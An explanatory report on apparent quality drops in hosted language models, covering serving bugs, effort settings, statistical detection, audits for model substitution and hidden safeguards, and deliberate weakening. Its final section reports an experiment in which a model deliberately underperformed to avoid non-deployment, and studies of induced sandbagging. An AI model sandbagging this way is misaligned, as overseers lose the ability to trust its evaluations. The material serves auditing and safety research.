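The first bug sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for a much longer context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once). It began on August 5 and at first affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed requests among servers made it far more common, and in the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first message, so some people had a run of bad answers while others noticed nothing. On Amazon Bedrock, a cloud platform that also offers Claude,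 the share never exceeded 0.18%.

The second bug, a faulty configuration introduced on August 25, sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. A few people who asked questions in English saw Thai characters in the answers, and some code contained obvious syntax errors. The bug affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 for about three days and Sonnet 4 for about eight.

The third bug arose when Anthropic changed how its models choose the next token. The new code used a fast, approximate method to find the most probable tokens, and a compiler bug made that method return completely wrong results on some of Google's TPU chips. Anthropic confirmed that the bug affected Haiku 3.5 and thought it might also have affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3. The same prompt could work on one attempt and fail on the next. The first bug is the only one for which Anthropic gave the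 share of requests affected.

Anthropic's tests missed the bugs partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so its final answer may still pass. The company's privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations where Claude had gone wrong. The bugs also produced different symptoms on different platforms, which made the reports look like random variation.

Anthropic said that it never lowers quality because of demand, time of day or server load. Outsiders cannot verify this, but stray Thai characters in the output and large differences between platforms fit a bug far better than a deliberate restriction. Willison noted in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* that such complaints often turn out to be unfounded, but this time a botched upgrade had degraded Opus 4.1 for 56.5 hours.

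OpenAI looked into similar complaints about Codex that autumn and found no single large cause. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025), a report written with the Codex team, lists several small ones. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, so OpenAI removed it. A bug also made the model switch languages mid-sentence in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7* (Editor J) reports that in May 2026 the head of Codex acknowledged two more bugs, which had degraded GPT-5.5 over the previous 48 hours.

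### Numerical compression

Providers can run a model more cheaply by storing its weights less precisely, a technique called quantisation. Cutting each weight from 16 bits to 4 reduces the memory they need to a quarter, but the weights must be rounded. If the nearest available values are multiples of 0.25, weights of 0.20 and 0.30 both become 0.25. One such error hardly matters, but billions of them can change which token the model ranks highest.

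Users often suspect providers of quantising models at busy times. In a Hacker News thread from January 2026, one commenter reasoned that an overloaded company can either refuse requests or make the model cheaper to run, and that users would only notice the refusals easily. This gives companies a motive, but the post-mortems from Anthropic and OpenAI don't list quantisation as a cause of the problems they describe.

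The nearest documented case is a precision mismatch that Anthropic found in December 2024. One part of its system compared token probabilities in 16-bit form and another in 32-bit form. In Anthropic's 16-bit format, probabilities of 0.4010 and 0.4005 both round to about 0.4004, while 32-bit arithmetic keeps them distinct. The two parts could therefore rank different tokens as most likely, and the system sometimes dropped the most likely token altogether. Anthropic added a workaround, then removed it in August 2025, believing it had fixed the cause. The removal exposed the compiler bug.

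### Effort settings and added instructions

The complaints about Claude in April 2026 had three causes, which Anthropic described in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. All three were in products built around the model, and the API was unaffected.

The first was the change to Claude Code's default reasoning effort. Anthropic lowered it from high to medium on March 4 because on high the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium had given only slightly worse results. Anthropic announced the change inside the product and later made the setting easier to see, but most users stayed on medium. It restored the higher default on April 7.

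The second cause was a bug. From March 26, Claude Code was supposed to discard old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Instead, it kept discarding reasoning at every turn after that, so the model had less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. Users saw it forget things and repeat itself. Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10.

The third was a system prompt instruction that Anthropic added on April 16 to make Claude less wordy. It limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final answer unless the task needed more. Weeks of internal testing had found no harm. A broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and Anthropic removed the instruction on April 20.

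Anthropic's staff had partly been using different builds from the public, and two unrelated experiments hid the reasoning bug from them. Users had better evidence from Stella Laurenzo's audit of 6,852 Claude Code session files, described in InfoQ (2026). The audit found that the model had become more likely to edit files straight away instead of researching the problem first, and that its reasoning had become shallower. The post-mortem doesn't confirm every claim in the audit, but the symptoms they describe match closely.

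Reasoning can also stop early when the user has changed nothing. *GPT-5.5's reasoning gets stuck at 516 tokens* (2026) describes a developer's audit of 390,195 Codex responses, 3,363 of which used exactly 516 reasoning tokens. The reported rate was 44.0% for GPT-5.5 and 1.3% for other models. These percentages must refer to a narrower group of responses, since 1.3% of all the responses would be more than 5,000.

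Another user ran a smaller test that is easier to interpret, trying one hard problem ten times. Four attempts stopped at 516 tokens and were all wrong, while six used 6,000 to 8,000 tokens and were all right. If length and correctness were unrelated, the four wrong answers would be the four short ones only once in 210 times. Users guessed that the service was assigning tasks fixed token budgets and misclassifying hard ones as easy, and some found that adding "THIS IS HARD" to the prompt helped. As of early July, OpenAI had not explained the pattern.

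### Long conversations

A model can get worse during a single session. When a Codex conversation nearly fills the context window, the service has the model summarize it, clears the conversation and continues from the summary, which OpenAI calls compaction. Each summary loses some detail, and a summary of a summary loses more. Tibo reports that performance fell as the number of compactions in a session rose, and that a growing share of sessions used them. OpenAI changed the method to avoid summaries of summaries and added a warning that long conversations can make the model less accurate.

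How well a model performs can depend heavily on how much of its earlier work the service keeps. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol scored three times as high on a set of puzzle games once the test software kept the model's earlier reasoning and used compaction. Compaction helps when the old material would otherwise be lost entirely. The model was the same in both tests, so someone who saw only the lower score would have badly underestimated it.

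### Chance

Language models generate words partly at random, so an unchanged model performs better in some weeks than in others. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reports that, in the 2023 study, the same version gave a different answer 2.8% and 7.0% of the time when asked again.

Suppose a model solves 80% of a programmer's tasks and the programmer gives it 20 a week. It will fail at four in an average week, but at seven or more in about 9% of weeks. Among 100,000 such users, about 9,000 would have that many failures in any given week with no change to the model. If even a few of them post about it, their complaints will look like a pattern.

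To tell a real fall from bad luck, a tester needs enough tasks. For a fall from p₁ to p₂, the number needed before and again after is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a fall that really happened. For a fall from 80% to 75%,

n ≈ 7.85 × (0.16 + 0.1875) / 0.0025 ≈ 1,090.

Someone who gives the model ten tasks a day would need about 109 days on each side, and would have to score every answer. Detecting a fall from 80% to 60% takes only about 80 tasks on each side, so users can reasonably trust their impression of a drop that large. Detecting a fall from 80% to 77% would take about 2,900 tasks on each side, so users have almost no way to perceive it. The drop from Anthropic's system prompt was this size, if the 3% figure means percentage points.

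Running the same tasks before and after requires fewer tasks, because difficulty no longer varies between the two runs. If 8% of the tasks changed from pass to fail and 3% from fail to pass, again a net loss of five points, about 340 tasks would be enough to detect the loss.

### Daily trackers

Marginlab, a group with no ties to the model developers, runs Claude Code every day on 50 tasks from SWE-Bench-Pro. According to *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift*, a change in the pass rate is significant if it reaches about 13.8 percentage points with 50 tasks, 4.8 with 350 or 2.3 with 1,400. The 13.8-point threshold matches a formula that assumes the normal pass rate is known exactly. Even under that assumption, a real fall of 13.8 points would register as significant only about half the time.

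Marginlab's founder conceded on Hacker News that the daily results were not very useful and that the weekly results were more sensitive. A larger sample would cost too much, since even 50 tasks a day would come to $100–150 at API prices. In the January thread, a co-author of the original SWE-bench test recommended running 300 tasks five or ten times a day.

An engineer from the Claude Code team also replied there and confirmed that the software around the model had a fault from January 26 to 28. Two days of testing at 50 tasks a day is 100 tasks, so the fault would have had to lower the score by about ten points to stand out. The tracker also uses the latest release of Claude Code, according to FeedBagel's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro*, so a drop may come from the tool rather than the model.

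A second tracker, described in *I tracked Claude Code and Codex pass-rates for 95 days*, covers both companies. Claude Code passed about 54% of tasks with Opus 4.6 and about 65% with Opus 4.7, then fell to 52% over about a week. Codex stayed between 54% and 58% through three model versions. Brown, who runs the tracker, treats the drop as real because the latest result was statistically significant at the 5% level. But if that result rests on 50 tasks, a 13-point drop is right at the threshold. Testing an unchanged model daily for 95 days would also produce about five false alarms at that level. A whole week of low scores would be much better evidence. Brown recommends being ready to switch models and sells a service for doing so.

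### Rising expectations

A new model impresses people at first, and they notice its flaws later. In *Study claims ChatGPT is losing capability, but some experts aren't convinced*, Willison (2023) thought this was the more likely explanation for the complaints about GPT-4, though he also criticised OpenAI for changing the model without release notes.

People may also give a model harder work as they come to trust it. If the model solves 90% of easy tasks and 50% of hard ones, its success rate will fall from 82% to 70% when a user's share of hard tasks rises from 20% to 50%. OpenAI found something like this among Codex users, who were connecting the model to more and more outside tools, although simple setups did better in its tests.

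This explanation is convenient for companies and hard to disprove, so it needs evidence as much as the others do. Anthropic could not at first distinguish the complaints of August 2025 and March 2026 from the usual ones, but both times users had noticed a real fault.

### Signs that point away from a safeguard

The most useful check is whether the decline depends on the subject, because most content filters act on particular subjects, while a faulty server affects all of them. But a restriction on an account, like the one behind the Codex rerouting, can affect everything that user asks, and so may be mistaken for a server fault. Low reasoning effort does the most damage on hard tasks, so someone whose hard tasks are all in biology may mistake it for a biology filter. Comparing tasks of similar difficulty in different subjects, and trying them from a second account, can help distinguish these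 causes.

| Cause | Sign that separates it from a safeguard |
|---|---|
| Serving bug | Unrelated subjects suffer; results differ between platforms; stray characters or broken syntax may appear |
| New version under an old name | Many kinds of task change on the same date, some for the better; a dated older version still behaves as before |
| Switch at a usage limit | The decline starts after a certain number of messages and ends when the limit resets |
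| Lower reasoning effort | Hard tasks suffer in every subject; raising the setting restores them |
| Numerical compression | Small losses appear across subjects, perhaps at busy hours, and more reasoning doesn't fully remove them |
| Changed system prompt | The app gets worse in many subjects while the API, given the same request and settings, does not |
| Long conversation | The same question gets a good answer in a new conversation |
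| Chance | The difference shrinks or disappears over several hundred repeated tasks |
| Rising expectations | Old prompts, rerun and scored without knowing the date, do as well as they did before |

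## Detecting from outside that a model was switched or changed

A user who suspects a switch usually compares today's answers with a memory of earlier ones, but an auditor can run a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is that the service's answers follow the same distribution as those of a trusted reference copy of the model. The auditor sends requests to both, computes a single number from the answers, and rejects the null hypothesis if that number would be very unlikely for two copies of the same model.

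A test's false-alarm rate is the chance that it flags an honest service, and its power is the chance that it flags a service that has changed the model. A low false-alarm rate is not enough, because a test that never flags anything has no false alarms but also detects no changes. Suppose an auditor checks 100 honest services and ten dishonest ones with a false-alarm rate of 5% and a power of 70%. The test will flag about five of the honest services and seven of the dishonest ones, so a flag alone is a poor basis for an accusation.

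A flag also does not identify the cause. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a test based only on answers cannot distinguish a different model from an added search tool or some other change in how the service runs.

Most research on these tests concerns relays, companies that resell access to other companies' models and can save money by serving a cheaper one. For example, *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) describes a service that charged the official price for GPT-5 but whose answers matched those of GLM-4-9B, a low-cost open model. An auditor who suspects a relay can compare its answers with those from the developer's own service, but may have nothing to compare against if the developer is the suspect.

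### What the service reports about itself

The easiest evidence to collect is the data the service sends with its answer. A model name in a log was enough to reveal the Codex reroute. Anthropic's API also returns separate token counts for each attempt at an answer. In an example from its documentation, the same request counts as 535 input tokens for Fable 5 and 412 for Opus 4.8, presumably because the two models divide text into tokens differently. So a token count that doesn't fit the named model is a clue that the model was switched. A long wait for the first word can be another clue, because it may include time spent on an attempt that a classifier blocked before it produced output, but a busy server also causes delays.

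All of this evidence comes from the party under suspicion. To find out how easily a relay could fake it, Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026) built one that secretly lowered the reasoning effort a customer had requested, as described in *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* The developers' services accepted every altered request without returning an error or indicating the effort actually used. With Gemini 3 Flash, an answer took 34.1 seconds at the requested effort and 7.6 seconds at the lowered effort. The relay then added a pause that brought the downgraded answer up to 31.6 seconds.

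A developer has more to lose than an anonymous relay by returning a false model name, so a switch shown in the developer's records is good evidence that one happened. The lack of any such entry is weaker evidence that nothing changed. For example, the model name would still have been correct when Fable 5's silent safeguard was active. An added instruction might have raised the input token count, but only if Anthropic counted text the customer hadn't sent.

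### Ranking one answer among a hundred

If the reports can't settle the question, the auditor has to examine the answers. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to do this for open models, whose weights anyone can download. The auditor sends each of 100 ordinary prompts to the service once and runs a trusted copy of the model 100 times on each prompt.

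The test then scores each answer by how predictable its tokens are to the trusted copy. At each position, the copy ranks all possible next tokens from most to least likely, and the score is the average logarithm of the ranks of the answer's tokens. An answer whose tokens rank 1, 1, 4 and 2 scores (0 + 0 + 1.39 + 0.69) / 4 ≈ 0.52. If 37 of the 100 reference answers score lower than the service's answer and none ties with it, the service's answer gets a rank of 0.37.

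If the service runs the same model, its answer is just one more draw from the same distribution, and its rank is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Over many prompts, the ranks should spread out evenly. Another model's ranks will tend to bunch together. With the n ranks sorted from r₁ to rₙ, the test measures bunching by

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ [(2i − 1)/(2n) − rᵢ]².

For four prompts, evenly spaced ranks of 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875 give a test statistic of 0.02, while ranks of 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95 give 0.61. The auditor rejects the null hypothesis if an honest service would produce a value at least as high as the observed one less than 5% of the time.

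Zhu and colleagues assumed that a provider might switch models on only some requests, so they averaged the test's power over every share of switched requests from 0% to 100%. When the substitute was the same model compressed to 4 bits per weight, average power was between 0.39 and 0.64 for the three models tested. For 8-bit versions it was below 0.14, so the test mostly missed them. For hidden system prompts that made the model answer harmful requests, it was 0.86 to 0.90. The test can therefore detect instructions that a provider adds in secret, at least if they change the model's behaviour drastically.

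The test also flagged Llama at two commercial providers in 96% and 99% of trials, compared with 9% when the researchers ran the same model themselves on a different chip. The cause of the difference at those providers is unknown and could be trivial. At a third provider, a rival test that compares answers character by character flagged Mistral every time because the service left out the space at the start of each answer. When the researchers restored the space, the rate fell to 21%.

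### Questions at the edge of what a model knows

Only the developer can run a closed model such as GPT-5.4, so an auditor has to use the developer's own API as the reference. In *KBF*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) look for questions that are obscure enough to separate models but not so obscure that the reference gives a different answer each time. For instance, GPT-5.4 reliably gives 126 °C as the boiling point of hexamethyldisilazane. A consistent wrong answer works just as well, because the test measures agreement with the reference, not accuracy.

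The reference model proposes the questions. The auditor keeps those that the model answers consistently when the settings change, and can also drop any that a small, cheap model answers the same way. The auditor then asks the reference model the remaining questions again, measures how often its answers differ from the earlier ones, and calculates a cautious upper limit for that rate. A service fails if its answers differ from the stored ones significantly more often than that limit.

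GPT-5.4 disagreed with itself on about five of its 317 questions (1.6%). The 99% upper limit on that rate is about 4.1%. A service that really ran GPT-5.4 and disagreed at that limit would average about 13 disagreements per audit and reach 20 or more in less than 5% of audits, so the test flags a service at about 20. A relay that secretly served GPT-4.1-nano instead would produce at least 228 disagreements.

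Fang and colleagues tested 16 endpoints (a model as served by a particular provider). Their test detected all 155 switches to a model that was cheaper or in the same price class. It had no false alarms in 16 comparisons of an endpoint with itself, or in another 28 in September, so the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 7%. The test missed 13 of the 85 switches to a more expensive model, because a stronger model can reproduce many of a weaker one's answers. Undisclosed fallbacks would normally be to a cheaper model, and the test is most reliable for those switches.

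The researchers applied the test to 28 endpoints on six relays, and it flagged seven, six of which were advertised as serving Claude. Once the questions are ready, an audit costs about $0.67 even for GPT-6 Astra. But the test is much less sensitive when a relay switches the model for only some requests. In simulations, a relay had to switch between 15% and 55% of requests, depending on the pair of models, before the test caught it 95% of the time.

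### Counting answers that stay surprising

*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for detecting when only a small share of answers comes from a substituted model. This is difficult mainly because honest providers run the same model in different ways. They may change the temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is, or penalise repetition. These choices shift all the answers somewhat, while a partial substitution makes only a few answers very unusual.

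The test scores each answer under the auditor's own copy of the model. A token's surprisal is the negative logarithm of its probability, so unlikely tokens have high surprisal. The score is

z = (total surprisal − expected total) / standard deviation.

If an answer has a total surprisal of 58, and the expected total under the model is 40 with a standard deviation of 5, then its score is z = 3.6. The auditor finds the temperature at which the scores of the whole batch add up to roughly zero, which removes most of the shift shared by all the answers. The auditor then counts the answers that still score above 3.

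To set the threshold, the auditor generates answers from the trusted copy under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations. Under each configuration, the number of answers that stand out may exceed the threshold in at most 5% of honest batches. For short answers from Qwen3.8-27B, the threshold was seven out of 200. If the provider switches 10% of requests to another model, about 20 of the 200 answers come from that model, and roughly eight of those have to stand out for the auditor to detect the switch.

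Mei and colleagues tried the test on 26 honest endpoints, and the highest false-alarm rate was 0.069. With 200 requests and 10% substitution, the test's power was at least 0.69 in 13 of 16 settings, which varied the substitute, the claimed model and the type of request. When the researchers calibrated the rank-based test for the same range of honest configurations, it had no power against 10% substitution in either of the two settings they tried.

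The weak results came when the substitute was the previous release of the claimed model. In one such setting with long answers, power never rose above 0.07, even with 400 requests, a quarter of them switched. Power also fell quickly as substitution became rarer, from a median of 0.99 across the 16 settings at 10% substitution to 0.55 at 5%.

The test flagged one honest provider, which openly adds its own system prompt, in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. That is a nuisance for an auditor who only wants to know which model is running, but encouraging for someone looking for hidden instructions.

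### Why these tests suit hidden safeguards poorly

The tests that rank answers or count surprising ones need the model's weights, so they can't be used on Claude, GPT or Gemini. Fang and colleagues' method doesn't need the weights, but its standard is the official service's normal behaviour, including any tools the service uses. A safeguard that the developer applies to everyone would be part of that standard, so comparing Anthropic's API with itself would give a match whether or not a safeguard was weakening some of the answers. The natural reference for Fable 5 was Mythos 5, but only vetted partners could use it.

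An auditor can instead compare a service's current answers with its earlier ones. When Fang and colleagues retested 11 endpoints after 179 days, ten still matched their old answers, but GLM-5's rate of disagreement had risen from 4.2% to 16.5%. This comparison could expose a safeguard that a provider added after launch, but not one present since launch, as Fable 5's was.

Most of the test questions are also about subjects that a hidden safeguard is unlikely to affect. For example, an instruction to be vague about training infrastructure would hardly change a model's answer about a boiling point. Fang and colleagues consider it a strength that their test is unaffected by added role prompts. This is useful for auditing relays, but it also means the test would probably miss a safeguard that works through an added prompt.

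Suppose that a safeguard affected requests at random, at the 0.03% rate Anthropic estimated for Fable 5. The chance that n requests include at least one affected request is 1 − 0.9997ⁿ. For 200 requests it is about 6%. For a 95% chance,

n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.9997) ≈ 10,000.

An auditor may also receive an affected answer without recognising it. If 1% of normal answers already look unusual and every weakened answer does too, the auditor has to distinguish a rate of 1% from one of 1.03%. With a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power, that takes about 680,000 requests. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes an audit method that calculates the required number of requests in advance, partly so that auditors can tell whether a given level of substitution is detectable on a reasonable budget. Substitution at a rate of 0.03% usually wouldn't be detectable on such a budget.

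Safeguards act on particular kinds of request. One that covers language model training might never be triggered by ten thousand requests for recipes, but be triggered several times by ten questions about a training run. An auditor with a good guess about the trigger can therefore detect the safeguard with far fewer requests than one who chooses requests at random.

### Changing one suspected trigger at a time

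Ferrara proposes a method called differential probing. The auditor keeps the task the same, changes one possible trigger, and measures how much the model's behaviour changes. Ferrara lists five types of trigger: the form of the prompt, technical data such as the API address, the apparent identity of the user, resemblance to known test material, and signs of monitoring. A system with a hidden trigger should react strongly to one of these and hardly at all to the others.

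The method works through a public API and needs no trusted copy of the model, but Ferrara has not yet tested the proposal. It would also miss any trigger that isn't on the list. A request's subject doesn't clearly fit any of the five types, so someone looking for a safeguard like Fable 5's would have to add it to the list.

The test that Zhang and colleagues developed for their relay study comes closest to a working version. The auditor sends the same puzzle twice, once at the high reasoning effort the customer pays for and once at low effort, in random order, and repeats this with new puzzles. If the relay secretly treats both requests the same way, each answer is equally likely to be better. The high-effort answer will be consistently better only if the relay provides the effort the customer paid for.

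The auditor can check the evidence after every pair and stop as soon as it is strong enough. If the high-effort answer has won s of the d pairs that were not tied, the evidence is

E = ∫₀¹ (1 + f)ˢ (1 − f)ᵈ⁻ˢ df,

and the relay passes when E reaches 20, which keeps the chance of passing a dishonest relay below 5%. Seven wins and no losses give (2⁸ − 1)/8 ≈ 31.9, which is enough.

In a controlled trial, all honest services passed, but only 3.7% of downgraded ones did. Seven commercial relays passed 69 of 89 audits. Nine failures pointed to less reasoning than the customer had requested, and 11 pointed to more, which can raise the customer's bill.

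The test worked for only 20 of the 27 models. It failed for GPT-6 Astra, for example, because the model did about as well on the puzzles at low effort as at high effort. An audit of Fable 5.2 would have cost more than $10. Both examples suggest that it's hard to find tasks that show when a strong model's effort has been reduced.

Zhang and colleagues send requests that should get different treatment and become suspicious when the results are equal. An auditor looking for a hidden safeguard would instead send requests that should get equal treatment and look for a difference in the results.

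### A small design

Suppose an auditor suspects that a service weakens its answers about training language models. The auditor writes 200 harmless scheduling puzzles, each in two versions, one about depots that exchange parcels and the other about chips that exchange data during a training run. Both versions have the same numbers and the same correct answer, so a program can mark them. The auditor sends all 400 requests in random order, each in a new conversation, with the same account and settings.

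Some models may simply find the chip version harder to read. The auditor therefore gives the same puzzles to a comparison model that has no such safeguard, such as an open model on the auditor's own computer. These invented results show how much this matters:

| | Suspected service | Comparison model |
|---|---|---|
| Parcel version correct | 160 of 200 | 150 of 200 |
| Chip version correct | 130 of 200 | 140 of 200 |
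| Only the parcel version correct | 40 | 25 |
| Only the chip version correct | 10 | 15 |
| Loss on the chip version | 15 points | 5 points |

The audit's results are worth investigating but are weak support for a public accusation. If the version made no difference to the suspected service, each of the 50 pairs with one correct answer would be equally likely to favour either version, and at least 40 would favour parcels in only about one audit in 80,000. But the comparison model also lost five points, which leaves only ten of the service's 15 lost points to explain. The standard errors of the two losses are about 3.4 and 3.1 points, so the 95% interval for the excess is roughly 1 to 19 points. With 800 puzzles and the same proportions, it would shrink to about 5.5 to 14.5 points.

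A real safeguard might also act on only some of the chip puzzles. If it affects 30% of them and reduces success on those from 80% to 50%, the overall success rate falls by only nine points. It might act on none of them if its classifier recognises that a puzzle about chips is not real training work, and a negative result would then mean very little. Real engineering questions would test such a classifier better, but it is hard to write matching questions that differ only in subject.

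Several other things could produce a false difference or hide a real one:

| Confounder | How it misleads | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Visible safeguards | An announced fallback or refusal looks like silent weakening | Record the model name and refusal reason, and analyse those answers separately |
| App and API | Fallback is automatic in Anthropic's apps but not in its API | Test one at a time |
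| Date | The service changes between the two versions | Send both versions of a puzzle close together, in random order |
| Memory | Earlier conversations affect the answer | Turn memory off |
| Marking | A marker who knows the version may be biased | Use a program or hide the version |
| Many triggers | Five separate tests at the 5% level give a 23% chance of at least one false alarm | Use a 1% level for each |

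Results can vary considerably with the test date. Zhang and colleagues tested the same model with the same settings on four dates about two weeks apart, and the gap between high and low effort ranged from 7 to 26 percentage points.

Even a large, repeatable difference between subjects does not prove that a safeguard caused it. The model may know less about chips than the comparison model does, or safety training may have made it more cautious about them. If two accounts send exactly the same text with the same settings and one consistently gets worse answers, missing knowledge can't be the reason. The auditor would still have to rule out differences in subscription, region or company experiments on some users.

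### What the provider's records could settle

An employee with access to the system could find out in minutes whether a model was switched or changed, while an outsider may not be able to tell even with thousands of requests. Internal records may show whether a classifier flagged a request and what the service did next. The employee could also repeat the request with the safeguard off to measure directly how much worse the safeguard makes the answer.

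A regulator with the power to demand those records could do the same for the public. In the Volkswagen case, researchers at West Virginia University measured emissions on the road and found that they didn't match the laboratory results, and the Environmental Protection Agency then took action. Differential probing could similarly give a regulator a reason to demand a model provider's records.

Cryptography may eventually allow checks without giving anyone access to the records. The provider would publish a commitment, a short code calculated from the model's weights that would not match any other weights. With each answer, the provider would supply a proof that the committed weights produced that answer. A zero-knowledge proof can do this without revealing the weights. Mei and colleagues cite research in which outsiders verify a model's computations despite small numerical differences between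 runs, but this verification requires the provider's cooperation.

The value of such a proof depends on what it covers. A proof about the weights alone would expose an undisclosed fallback, but it could miss an instruction the provider had added to the request. Exposing the instruction would also require covering the exact text the model received, and exposing a steering vector or an adapter would require covering every step of the computation. Even a complete proof would show only that the user got the model the provider had committed to, and it would still be valid if safety training had already weakened that model.

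## Telling a deliberately weakened model from a weak one

Tests that detect a substituted model don't help when the right model answers but does worse than it could. A poor answer from a deliberately weakened model can look exactly like one from a less capable model. Telling them apart requires estimating what the model could have done, which outsiders rarely know.

### Holding back and being held back

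A model that deliberately performs below its ability is sandbagging. Researchers mostly worry about this in safety tests, because a model that hides a dangerous ability could be released with too few safeguards. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers told a model that its goal was to advance mathematics, but that it would not be deployed if it got more than half of its answers right. The model scored lower than it did without the warning, and wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform.

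A provider can also weaken a model from outside, as Anthropic did with Fable 5's silent safeguard. Ferrara notes that an operator can install sandbagging or a model can acquire it in training. If a model decides to hold back, its reasoning may show that decision, whereas a model whose activations the provider has altered may be doing its best and have no such decision to show. The two cases overlap when the provider instructs the model to underperform, because the model then holds back knowingly but at the provider's direction.

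In the system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that its monitoring found no instances of sandbagging. This is some evidence that the models were not deliberately underperforming on their own, but it is not evidence about whether a provider has weakened a model.

### A model with a dial

*Can We Make an LLM Dumber, or Is It Just Playing Dumb?* (Gan, Liang and colleagues, November 2026) tests whether a deliberately weakened model fails in the same way as a naturally weaker one. The researchers assembled 1,985 questions that a program could mark: 495 in mathematics, 499 in programming, 492 multiple-choice reasoning questions and 499 tasks that required calling a software tool. They gave them all to six open models at two temperature settings and used the results to estimate each question's difficulty.

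The estimate assumes that a model of ability θ answers a question of difficulty b correctly with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where a measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Take a = 1, a strong model with θ = 1 and a weak one with θ = −1. On an easy question with b = −3, they succeed 98% and 88% of the time. On a harder one with b = 0, they succeed 73% and 27% of the time. A naturally weaker model should therefore lose most on the harder questions.

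To weaken a model called Qwen3.5-4B, Gan and colleagues trained a LoRA adapter on answers from the smaller Qwen3-1.7B. They then multiplied the adapter's effect by an adjustable number α, so that the model used W + αBA in place of each adapted weight matrix W. At α = 0 the model is unchanged, and higher values weaken it more. They judged the result by three criteria:

1. The model reaches the score the researchers asked for.
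2. It loses the questions that a naturally weaker model would lose.
3. It makes the same kinds of error as that weaker model.

The adapter did well on the first criterion. On new reasoning questions, it scored 72.2% against a target of 71.1% and 55.9% against a target of 53.3%, an average miss of 1.9 points. That average covers only two targets, and the adapter missed by 7 points on tool use.

### Errors that pile up on one letter

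The errors on multiple-choice questions looked much less natural. At the strongest setting, 97% of the new errors landed on the letter D. Accuracy fell to 23.7%, the share of questions whose correct answer was D. Two Llama models weakened in the same way favoured A. The smaller model that supplied the training answers showed no such bias.

Before choosing a letter, a model gives each one a score. At α = 0.5 the adapter raised D's score by 1.14 on average and changed the others much less. If B leads D by 3.0 to 2.2, adding 1.14 to D changes the answer, but it isn't enough to overcome a lead of five points. The answers that changed had originally led by an average of 1.07, compared with 4.99 for the rest.

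Gan and colleagues measured this shift on half of the questions and subtracted it on the other half. Accuracy rose from 52.6% to 73.2%. They report this as recovering 52% of the loss, though their published unweakened accuracy of 89.4% implies 56%. For an adapter trained by another method, the correction recovered 59%. Much of the apparent loss of skill was therefore a preference for one letter, and the model could still work out many of the answers.

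However, the 97% figure comes from an extreme setting. The next table shows results from a milder setting, where the weakened model scored about as well as the smaller model.

| Reasoning questions | Full model | Weakened model | Smaller model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 88.7% | 75.3% | 73.4% |
| Easy questions | 98.2% | 78.2% | 83.3% |
| Medium questions | 94.9% | 79.7% | 86.7% |
| Hard questions | 62.1% | 41.4% | 15.2% |
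| Share of the most common letter | not given | 46% | 27% |

The weakened model got more of the easy questions wrong than the smaller model did, but it got more of the hard ones right. This pattern is a useful clue to deliberate weakening, though the sample is small. Judging by the percentages, the weakened model seems to have scored 12 out of 29 on the hard questions.

The errors looked much more natural in tool use, where the model has to write a structured request and so cannot default to a single letter. Wrong values made up 95% of the errors examined in the weakened model and 89% in the smaller one. The two error distributions were 0.09 apart on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). But the letter distributions in the table are only about 0.04 apart on the same scale, so the contrast between reasoning and tool use is less clear at mild settings than the 97% suggests. The tool-use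 result also comes only from Qwen models.

Reading the answers did not reveal which model had been weakened. Two people labelled the type of error in 740 answers without knowing which model had written them, and on reasoning their labels were distributed almost identically for the weakened and smaller models. The categories may have been too coarse to show a difference. A third model, deliberately sabotaged for comparison, differed from the smaller model by only 0.02 on the reasoning questions, but it stood out clearly when the researchers included tool use.

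### Why simpler methods miss the target

Gan and colleagues also asked models to answer a given percentage of the questions correctly. The table shows accuracy on the reasoning questions. For the adapter, the requested level is a percentage of the model's normal score.

| Requested level | Qwen3.5-4B with adapter | Qwen3.5-4B, prompted | Claude Opus 5, prompted | Gemini 3.1 Pro, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
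| No request | 90.2% | 90.2% | 96.8% | 97.6% |
| 80% | 72.2% | about 90% | 98.0% | 96.8% |
| 60% | 55.9% | about 90% | 98.0% | 91.6% |
| 40% | about 36% | 89.6% | 22.4% | 12.8% |
| 20% | 23.7% | not reported | 1.2% | not reported |

A plausible explanation for Claude and Gemini's sudden drop is that the model is given one question at a time and has no count of its earlier answers. If its target is 60% correct, any single question is more likely than not to be one it should get right, so it answers nearly all of them correctly. At 40%, the same reasoning leads it to answer most of them wrongly. To hit the target, it would have to choose at random which questions to answer correctly.

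The effects of other wordings were just as hard to control. GPT-5.6 still scored 97.6% when asked to imitate a much weaker model, but only 32% when asked to answer as a beginner student.

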